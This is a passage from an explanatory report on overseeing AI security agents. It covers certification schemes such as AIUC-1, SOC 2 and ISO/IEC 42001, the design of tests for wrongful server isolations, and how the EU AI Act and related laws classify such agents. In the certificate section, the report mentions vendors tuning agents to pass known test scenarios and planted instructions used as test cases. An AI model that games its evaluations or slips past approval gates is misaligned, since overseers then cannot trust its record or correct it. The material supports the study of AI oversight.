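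Critics have focused on OpenAI's limits on access. OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat, and that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. The terms Mowshowitz quotes also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

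The example firm can borrow the better terms of these agreements. It has good reasons to keep server names and unpatched flaws out of a published report, but it should list those categories before the audit starts, when nobody knows which findings they would hide. The board should receive the full report, as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will from Transluce. The auditor should choose which night analysts to interview and speak to them without the SOC manager present, because these analysts are the most likely to know how often somebody approves a server isolation without reading the request.

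## What existing standards and certificates cover

Auditing the example firm's own rule takes much skilled work, so the firm may prefer to rely on certificates its vendor already holds. None of the five most relevant schemes specifically requires a written rule for when a security agent must ask a person. AIUC-1, the only one designed for AI agents, lists human approval as an optional control.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | How often | Escalation rule |
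|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI systems | A certification body | Yearly, with a full reassessment every three years | Not specifically required |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | A certification body | Yearly, with a full reassessment every three years | Not specifically required |
| SOC 2 | The controls of a company that provides a service | A licensed accounting firm | Usually yearly | Covered only if the company lists it as a control |
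| STAR registry | A provider's security controls | The provider itself or an outside assessor | Depends on the type of listing | Not specifically required |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | An accredited auditor, plus AIUC's own technical tests | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Approval of sensitive actions is optional |

### Certificates for an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 are international standards for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage an area of its work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation identifies the risks of its AI systems, chooses controls and checks whether they work. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the same for information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and an organisation must justify leaving any of them out. An auditor could confirm that the example firm has assessed the risk of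 wrong isolations without examining any isolations.

Certification auditors check whether an organisation follows its own procedures, so the firm can make these audits more useful by adding its isolation row to its documented procedures. Auditors could then pick a few server isolations and ask to see the approvals.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets additional requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that it includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. These criteria should make auditors more likely to understand AI, but the audit still assesses the management system.

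According to IEC (2025), ISO/IEC 42001 certification is open to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems. The example firm and its vendor could therefore each hold a certificate, and the vendor's certificate would not cover the firm. IEC also calls this certification a "third-party conformity assessment activity". The EU AI Act uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly, so the certificate is not the assessment that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

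In a SOC 2 report, a licensed independent accountant assesses the controls over an organisation's information systems against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. SOC here stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre, and the result is a report, not a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

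In a SOC 2 report, the vendor describes its own controls and an accountant tests them. If the description includes "the agent cannot isolate a listed server without a recorded approval", the accountant will test that control. Otherwise, the report may cover backups, passwords and staff screening without mentioning the agent's limits. A large customer may be able to persuade the vendor to add such a control.

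The AICPA has proposed an update to the SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also proposed updating the criteria for describing the system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI, but reports that vendors provide in December 2026 still use the existing criteria.

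The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for companies that provide AI services. One control in version 1.1 requires a provider to maintain audit policies and review them at least annually or after significant changes. A provider could meet this requirement without ever auditing whether its agent obtained approvals.

Providers can list their assessments in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR registry. Some listings are self-assessments, so a buyer has to check whether an independent assessor was involved. In June 2026, the alliance announced that registered companies with an AIUC-1 certificate could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listing. The trustmark makes the certificate easier to find but involves no further testing.

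### A certificate for the agent itself

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, contains the full requirements. Accredited auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent then faces thousands of adversarial prompts.

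This is much closer to the example firm's problem than a management system audit. The July 2026 release covers the firm's needs unevenly, though:

| What the example firm needs | Status in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| The agent can use only approved tools | Core control |
| Limits on how often it can act alone | Core control |
| A log of every tool call | Core control |
| A person's approval before sensitive actions | Optional |
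| A way for users to pause or stop the agent | Optional |
| A record of who approved each action | Optional |
| A log that nobody can alter unnoticed | Optional |
| Few wrong isolations | No standard test, but a vendor can define it as an additional risk to test |

These choices make sense for a general standard like AIUC-1, which also applies to customer service chatbots. Much of the testing concerns angry replies, invented facts and off-topic conversations about politics or health, and requiring a person to approve a chatbot's actions would often defeat the chatbot's purpose. But approval and a stop control are too important to be optional for an agent that can disconnect servers, so a buyer should ask which optional controls the vendor selected.

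In the most relevant test, outside experts check the agent's tool calls every quarter for unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions beyond its scope. But the example firm authorises its agent to isolate workstations, even healthy ones, so an agent that isolated ten healthy workstations an hour could pass this test and still be useless.

Most doubts about AIUC-1 concern its independence. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

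AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on claims if certified agents failed. This incentive is real, but it covers only the losses that the policies insure. If a policy excludes orders a customer loses during an outage, AIUC has little financial reason to test whether agents wrongly isolate systems.

The vendor also influences the result. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor, as it does for SOC 2, where Zeltser thinks promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the reports' credibility. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the Peer Review Board of the AICPA, the accountants' professional association, has issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work.

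In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). Buyers get evidence about both the company and the agent, but combining the two schemes does not by itself make AIUC-1's optional controls mandatory.

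### Guidance without a certificate

Voluntary guidance on agents tends to be stricter about human approval than the certificates are. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main security risks of AI agents, recommends narrow permissions, so that an agent that summarises emails, for example, can read them but not send or delete any. The SANS Critical AI Security Guidelines call for human oversight of "critical operations" and clearly defined permissions for each agent.

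Governments have made similar recommendations. In their joint guidance of May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies recommended keeping human approval for high-impact actions. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations define checkpoints that require human approval, for example before an irreversible action. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, was still setting up a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*.

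No certifier will confirm that a firm has followed this advice. Terms such as "critical" and "high-impact" are also too vague to audit until somebody defines them. The example firm defines them in its row by listing its servers and requiring the duty manager's approval for each. It could then write the guidance into its contract with the vendor or use it as an audit criterion.

### How a certified agent can exceed its limits

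Suppose the example firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its vendor's agent holds an AIUC-1 certificate. During a malware outbreak, an engineer raises the agent's limit from 10 workstation isolations an hour to 50. The firm's procedures require the SOC manager to approve such a change, but the engineer, in a hurry, forgets to ask. Nobody restores the old limit. Two weeks later, the agent mistakes a faulty software update for malware and isolates 43 workstations in an hour, 33 more than the row allows.

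Both certificates stay valid. At the next yearly visit, the ISO auditor checks that the firm has a procedure for changing its AI settings and examines five of the year's 200 changes. If the auditor picks them at random, the raised limit has a 2.5% chance of being among them. Even if it is, the auditor would normally record a failure to follow the procedure and ask for a correction, and a firm rarely loses its certificate over one such failure.

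The AIUC-1 certificate stays valid because the vendor's product enforced the limit in its settings, even though that limit was wrong. AIUC itself warns the Financial Stability Board about relying on such evidence, and proposes stating that provider-level certifications "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a customer has configured and controlled an AI system properly.

A test of the agent's behaviour at the firm would have found the raised limit within minutes. The tester could request eleven isolations of spare computers in an hour and see whether the policy software blocked the eleventh. But a pass would apply only to that day's settings and would not show whether the firm notices when someone changes them. A management system audit checks that, which is why Zeltser advises buyers to look for both kinds of certificate.

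The same gap exists when the agent changes. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to test significant changes internally before deployment and to name someone who approves them, but the outside tests are quarterly. If the vendor releases a new model every month, customers may use two new models before the next outside test. A buyer should ask which version the last quarterly test covered and when the certificate expires.

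### What a certificate for security agents would need

A useful certificate would specify the actions an agent may take and how often it may be wrong. For the isolation agent, it could look like this:

| Element | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Defined actions | Isolate and reconnect workstations and servers, and nothing else |
| Tested version | The model, instructions, tools, policy software and settings |
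| Test scenarios | Real infections, faulty updates that resemble malware, planted instructions, missing logs, approvers who do not answer |
| Permitted errors | No isolation without a required approval; wrong isolations in under 5% of harmless scenarios; missed infections in under 10% of real ones |
| Retesting | Before a new model reaches customers, and at least quarterly |
| Surveillance | Unannounced tests of the version customers use; reports of serious incidents within days |
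| Withdrawal | Suspension if the product bypasses an approval; notice to every customer |

AIUC's submission contains a good starting point for the first two elements. AIUC proposes that financial firms define an "operating envelope" for each AI system, covering its permitted actions, limits, approval requirements and escalation rules. A certificate could state the envelope in which the certifier tested the agent, so a customer whose settings fall outside it would know that the test results may not apply.

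A single bypassed approval should fail the product, because it means the policy software's fixed rules have failed. The certificate should allow some errors of judgement, such as mistaking a software update for malware, because every agent will sometimes make them. Allowing none would reward vendors for building agents that hardly ever isolate anything, so the certificate also needs a limit on missed infections.

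The number of scenarios determines how fair the test is. Suppose the certifier wants an agent that wrongly isolates a machine in 5% of harmless scenarios to have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the scenarios are independent, three possible tests give these results:

| Harmless scenarios | Wrong isolations allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 5% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 2% |
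|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 70% |
| 400 | 12 | 4% | 94% |

All three tests are equally good at rejecting the bad agent, but the smallest also rejects the good one 70% of the time. A vendor that has a good agent and releases a model every month would fail the medium test by chance about three or four times a year. The certifier therefore needs about 400 scenarios of this kind, plus a separate set of real infections.

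Allowing repeated attempts weakens any of these tests. An agent with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The certifier should limit the number of attempts and publish the failed ones. It should also keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly, because a vendor that knows them all can tune its agent to pass.

The permitted rate also depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. If the example firm's agent investigates 10,000 harmless alerts a month and isolates a computer in 5% of them, it will wrongly isolate a computer 500 times a month. A 5% limit is reasonable only if the test consists of hard cases, such as faulty updates, which make up a small part of the firm's alerts. To show that the rate is under 0.1% across ordinary alerts, the certifier would need to see the agent handle about 3,000 scenarios without a mistake. The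 certificate should describe the mix so that customers do not mistake the test's error rate for the rate they will see.

When a model changes, AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment instead of a complete one if the vendor can show which parts the change did not affect. A new model requires the certifier to repeat the judgement scenarios, while a new server list format requires only a test of the policy software. AIUC also lists new instructions, tools, permissions and approval thresholds as changes that should trigger a reassessment, so a certificate tied only to the model version would not account for many of them.

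Withdrawing a certificate works only if customers find out quickly. The certifier could keep a public register that software can read, and the example firm's policy software could check it every hour. If the certifier suspended the certificate, the agent would fall back to L2 until someone had assessed the problem.

### Whether such a certificate is worth having

The main argument for a certificate is economic. A vendor with 500 customers can pay for 400 well-designed scenarios once, while few of those customers could build even 50. A certifier can also demand evidence that vendors withhold from customers. Published error rates would help buyers compare products better than a vendor's claim of 99% confidence does. They would also help with the lack of established audit frameworks, which 54% of practitioners reported to SANS.

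Critics can reply that an agent's safety depends on local context. No certifier knows that ORD-01 takes the example firm's orders or that the help desk has lost its night shift. This objection is convincing against a certificate that declares an agent safe to use without approval, but much weaker against one that confirms the product enforces whatever limits a customer sets. The customer still has to choose the limits, but can be more confident that the settings work.

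The speed of change is a harder problem, because retesting before each release would delay improvements as well as new faults. If a vendor needs two weeks to certify a model that recognises a new kind of ransomware, its customers spend those two weeks with a worse agent. A certifier could run the scenarios automatically within a day, but they would mostly cover known attacks.

Certifiers could reduce this problem by certifying the policy software separately from the model. Testers can check the policy software thoroughly because it applies fixed rules, and since it changes less often, its certificate could remain valid through many model updates. For the model, the certifier could publish the latest test results without a pass mark and let each firm compare them with its own costs.

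Certificates may also make buyers complacent. In the SANS survey, 47% of practitioners trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, and certificates could increase that share. AIUC, which has a commercial interest in certification, acknowledges that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If every vendor passed the same flawed test, thousands of firms would miss the same risks. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also treats the quality of outside AI assurance as still needing government support.

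Nobody has measured whether a certificate would make firms check their agents less, so this risk is hard to weigh against the savings. A narrow certificate seems worth trying because it replaces tests that most customers cannot run themselves. The quickest way to create one may be to write a stricter version of AIUC-1 for agents that can contain attacks. It would require approval gates, stop controls and protected approval records, and add tests for wrong and missed isolations. An organisation that does not sell the insurance would do the testing.

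## Whether the EU AI Act and other European law apply

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems, and the example firm's isolation agent is almost certainly not one of them. A security agent that can shut down a turbine, or one that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data, may well be high-risk. European data protection and cybersecurity laws can apply to all of these agents, whatever their status under the AI Act.

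### How the Act classifies a system

Article 6 of the Act contains the test for high-risk status. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission explained how it interprets that article in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The Commission had not published one by early December.

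Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably use them as a benchmark anyway. The draft is also slightly out of date because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, including its definition of a safety component.

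A vendor can work through the test in five steps:

1. Check that the software is an AI system, which means that it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. The preset responses in the example firm's security product follow rules that people wrote, so they probably fall outside the Act at this step.
2. Establish the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.
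3. Check the product route in Article 6(1). A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.
4. Check the uses listed in Annex III, which Article 6(2) makes high-risk. The list covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure and employment, but only the specific uses named within each area count.
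5. If the system matches one of those uses, check the exemption in Article 6(3). It covers four kinds of minor task, such as sorting incoming documents, and never applies if the system profiles people.

The second step gives vendors a lot of influence over the result, but the European Commission limits that influence. If a vendor advertises its response agent for "every environment, from office laptops to power stations", power stations are among the intended uses, even if the terms of service exclude them.

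Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a firm that starts using an office security agent on a control network could become responsible for the agent's conformity assessment.

Human approval does not change an agent's classification. In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission explains that classification depends only on the intended purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A vendor therefore cannot make a high-risk agent low-risk by moving it from L4 to L2. The degree of human involvement matters only as evidence for the exemption, for instance to show that a system only prepares material for someone else's assessment. An agent that recommends a specific decision in a specific case does more than that, so even an L1 agent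 can fail to qualify.

Splitting the work between several agents does not avoid high-risk classification either. Suppose one agent collects employees' badge records, a second looks for unusual working hours and a third ranks the employees by risk. The first might qualify for the exemption on its own, but under paragraph 75 the three count as a single system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that only isolates infected laptops, and whose results do not feed the ranking, would not be part of that system.

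### The exclusion for cybersecurity tools

Annex III, point 2, covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a security agent at a data centre or a water company would fall outside this point if cybersecurity is its only intended purpose.

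According to paragraphs 180 to 190 of the draft, the European Commission counts something as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so prevents or limits injury to people or physical damage to property. A fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but software that improves efficiency or predicts network load does not, even though its failure could interrupt a service.

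The draft lists cybersecurity tools that fall outside point 2. One detects unauthorised access, and another identifies suspicious email addresses and stolen data. The list also includes an AI honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers, which the Commission describes as identifying and neutralising threats in real time. The exclusion therefore covers tools that act alone as well as tools that only raise alerts.

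The Commission also reads point 2 as covering a system only if the organisation using it is a critical entity, meaning that its government has identified it as one under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to do so. The same agent can therefore be high-risk at a large water supplier and unregulated at a small one. The list of critical entities is confidential, and a vendor often won't know which of its customers are on it, so the draft suggests that critical entities demand compliance in their contracts without revealing their status.

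### An agent that isolates office computers

The example firm's agent is not part of a regulated product, and the firm does not run critical infrastructure. If the firm were a cloud provider that its government had identified as critical, the answer would probably be the same, because isolating infected computers is a cybersecurity purpose.

The agent's search of employees' login records for malware should not count as an employment use under Annex III. Point 4 covers systems that monitor and evaluate the behaviour of people at work, but the Commission excludes systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for purposes such as protecting property and company assets.

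The vendor therefore needs no conformity assessment under the AI Act. It also doesn't need the Article 6(3) exemption, which would require it to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The firm's main remaining duty under the Act is in Article 4, which, as amended, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI systems, but not to guarantee any particular level. The firm could sensibly meet this duty by training the night analysts in how the agent fails.

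A new use could change the agent's classification. For example, the personnel department might ask the SOC to have the agent rank employees by how carelessly they behave online, so that managers can warn the worst. The agent would then be evaluating workers' behaviour, and the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system. The isolation row should therefore state who may use the agent's records and for what purpose.

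### An agent that can stop physical processes

Suppose a power company runs a security agent in the network that controls its turbines. The agent looks for intruders and can shut down a turbine if it concludes that an intruder has taken over the turbine's controller. The company is a critical entity, so the classification depends on whether the agent is a safety component.

A security agent that can shut down a turbine is a safety component if the vendor advertises the shutdown as a way to stop a hijacked turbine from injuring staff or destroying itself. Preventing physical harm is then part of the agent's intended purpose, and the European Commission lists triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions as a safety function.

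The classification is harder if the vendor calls the agent a cybersecurity tool and describes the shutdown as containment. The vendor can cite Recital 55. Because an intruder is a third party, it can also cite paragraph 185, which excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. If the turbine has a separate protection system that would prevent an accident anyway, that is also relevant under paragraph 186.

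But under the Act's definition, a component is also a safety component if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property, whatever the vendor intended. The European Union reinforced this in July with Article 6(1b), under which AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" count as safety components. The new paragraph is an exception to a rule about software for convenience and efficiency, so a court might not apply it to security tools. However, Recital 55 is only explanatory, and the Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override an article.

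The Commission's example also supports classifying the agent as high-risk. The draft guidelines exclude a tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for attacks, but that tool only alerts staff and works independently of the systems that physically control the grid. An agent that can shut down a turbine does more than alert staff and is not independent of the physical control systems. On balance, the vendor should treat the agent as high-risk until the final guidelines or a court settle the question.

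Paragraph 70 suggests that the company could not avoid this by requiring an operator to approve each shutdown, although the draft is inconsistent. The draft excludes a system that predicts outages, partly because the system leaves the decision to the control room. It also treats the detection of anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not when an operator checks the anomalies. These examples are too similar for a vendor to rely on the difference. Removing the shutdown tool from the agent's account is safer, because the agent would then resemble the excluded monitoring tool.

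### An agent that scores employees as insider threats

An insider threat is a person who misuses legitimate access, such as an employee who copies customer data before joining a competitor. Suppose the example firm buys an agent that gives every employee a risk score from 0 to 100, based on downloads, working hours and badge records.

The European Commission's draft supports both treating the agent as high-risk and excluding it. Paragraph 276 counts "employee risk profiling" as monitoring behaviour, which would make the agent high-risk under Annex III, point 4. The next paragraph excludes systems that exclusively protect company assets, and a vendor would describe the agent as one of these.

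The two paragraphs are compatible if the exclusion depends on how the score is used. If the SOC uses the score only to choose which downloads to inspect, the vendor can reasonably argue that the exclusion applies. If managers also use the score in appraisals or dismissals, its purpose is no longer exclusively to protect assets. This is true even if a manager formally makes the decision, because the Commission counts a system as making employment decisions when people rely significantly on its output.

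In practice, a firm will find it difficult to keep the two uses apart, because a high score leads to an investigation, which may lead to a dismissal. The exclusion also comes from the Commission's draft interpretation, not from Annex III itself, so a vendor that relies on it takes a legal risk.

If point 4 applies, the agent cannot qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, because giving people risk scores is profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. It removes the exemption only from systems that match a use in Annex III, so profiling does not make a system high-risk by itself.

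Some versions of this product are illegal however the firm uses the score. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that analyses employees' voices on phone calls for signs of anger, to find people with a grudge, would risk breaching this prohibition.

### Security agents inside regulated products

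The exclusion in Recital 55 applies only to critical infrastructure. The European Commission states that a cybersecurity component in a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property.

An infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a hospital patient, might have built-in AI that blocks suspicious network traffic. If the AI mistakes an alarm signal for an attack and blocks it, nurses may not learn that the patient is in danger. The AI will probably be high-risk under the AI Act if the medical device rules require a third-party assessment of the pump. Selling the AI separately, as an add-on or a remote service, would not change this as long as the provider intends it to be part of the pump. A general SOC agent that monitors a hospital's network is not part of the pump.

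Radio equipment shows how both conditions matter. The category includes most products that communicate wirelessly, such as office routers and smart thermostats. If the AI in an office router wrongly blocks a laptop, the user loses access but nobody gets hurt, so the AI is not a safety component. The AI in a smart thermostat is not high-risk if a fault only makes the room uncomfortable, but it meets the first condition if its failure could cause injury.

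The second condition, the third-party assessment, must also concern health and safety. The new Article 6(1c) excludes products that need a third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals. A manufacturer still cannot avoid high-risk status by choosing an internal check over a third-party assessment where the product rules allow either. The draft treats an internal check that depends on applying official standards as equivalent to a third-party assessment.

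Factory machinery used to follow the same route, but the July amendment moved the detailed requirements into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add rules to that law that give a consistent level of protection, and they should apply by 2 August 2028.

### What high-risk status would require

Four articles matter most for an escalation rule:

| Article | Who | Main duty | Example for the turbine agent |
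|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test against criteria set beforehand, throughout the system's life | Test how often the agent shuts down a healthy turbine |
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Log the evidence and command for each shutdown |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Let people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely | Give the control room a stop button that leaves the turbine in a safe state |
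| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people with enough authority, monitor the system and keep its logs | Train the night operators and let them overrule the agent |

Article 14 requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action, so an L3 or even an L4 agent could comply. Only certain biometric identification systems need two people to confirm a result. The article also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, although the experiments on approval suggest that awareness alone would not make them catch the agent's mistakes.

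An escalation rule would still be the natural way for a deployer to show how it meets these duties. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A row that names the approver and the person who can stop the agent records most of that assignment. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must also suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer has to inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, so the firm could not introduce the insider-threat agent secretly.

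Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A firm that deletes logs after 30 days would breach this requirement. A firm that keeps them for only six months would have none from the first half of the year when a yearly audit takes place.

Providers must complete a conformity assessment before they sell a high-risk system. For the critical infrastructure and employment uses, the provider does this itself. It confirms that its quality management system and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The vendor of the turbine agent would therefore assess its own system, and its customer would get a signed declaration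 instead of independent test results. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems, for example by signing a false declaration, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which could burden a vendor that replaces its AI model every month. However, changes that the vendor planned and documented in the original assessment may not count as substantial. For example, the vendor could describe in advance which tests each new model must pass.

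### Dates and harmonised standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Union postponed both dates, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as the turbine and insider-threat agents | 2 December 2027 |
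| Regulated products and their safety components, such as the infusion pump | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the Act's cut-off date get a grace period. It covers every later copy of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change significantly. Security agents may lose this protection quickly. The amendment does not specify whether a new AI model is a significant change, but a vendor that advertises its new model as a major advance will struggle to argue that the design stayed the same.

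Harmonised standards would tell vendors in detail how to comply. If a provider follows one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems is available, while the rest are still in development.

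The available standard is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard to support the Act. It covers the provider's quality management system under Article 17 (BSI, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives.

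A vendor can therefore use a standard to show that its process is orderly, but there is no harmonised standard for logging or human oversight. To judge before December 2027 whether its stop button is good enough, the company in the turbine example has to work from the text of Article 14.

### Laws that apply whatever the AI Act's answer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies in full alongside the AI Act. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when another law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

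Isolating an employee's laptop for an hour is unlikely to be significant enough. Disabling a freelancer's account for a week might be, because they could not work or earn. Suspending an employee because of an insider-threat score almost certainly would be. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to the insider-threat agent even if a manager signs the suspension.

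A human reviewer therefore matters under the GDPR, although having one does not affect classification under the AI Act. European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement, which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The example firm should add an L2 gate for any action that could cause a person to lose pay or employment, and give the reviewer the evidence as well as the score. It would probably also need a data protection impact assessment before scoring employees.

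NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services. EU countries apply it through their own laws. The example firm is large enough, so whether it is covered depends on its sector. NIS2 would normally cover a wholesale food distributor but probably not a furniture retailer.

Under NIS2, an organisation's management must approve its cybersecurity risk measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. Managers can be liable for infringements. The directive requires measures for incident handling, business continuity and access control. An agent that can disconnect servers affects all three, although the directive does not mention escalation rules for AI agents. The board could approve a short policy that sets the largest loss an agent may risk without asking and names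 who may issue grants, and would not need to sign every row. This would also settle the disagreement about acceptable AI risk that many security executives report.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of the corresponding parts of NIS2. DORA has applied since January 2025 and makes the management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. It also requires plans for containing incidents, so a bank that adds a response agent should include it in those plans. If a vendor's service supports a critical or important function, the bank's contract must include rights of access, inspection and audit. These rights give banks a legal basis to demand the evidence that vendors tend to withhold.

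The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of hardware and software. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Products must have secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access and receive security updates. The Act generally does not cover a service that runs entirely in the cloud, but it covers remote processing that a product needs to work.

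Some security products face stricter checks under this law than high-risk agents do under the AI Act. Intrusion detection and prevention systems need a third-party assessment. Products that remove malware or collect security logs need one too, unless the manufacturer applies recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme. The assessor would therefore examine a response agent built into such a product. But the assessment concerns whether attackers can compromise the product, so a secure agent that isolates the wrong server every week could still pass.

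To avoid duplicate checks, EU law counts a high-risk AI system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if its declaration of conformity shows that it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. The system must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements on human oversight and logging.

These laws also set reporting deadlines, which an agent working at night can complicate:

| Law | What to report | First deadline |
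|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 | A significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| DORA | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Cyber Resilience Act (manufacturers) | An actively exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours after becoming aware |

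If the agent contains an attack at 2 a.m. on Saturday and nobody reads its report until Monday, the firm could argue that it became aware of the attack on Monday. A regulator could reply that the firm chose a system that recorded the attack without alerting anyone. The row should therefore require the agent to alert a named person whenever it finds evidence that might be reportable, even when it is allowed to contain the attack on its own.

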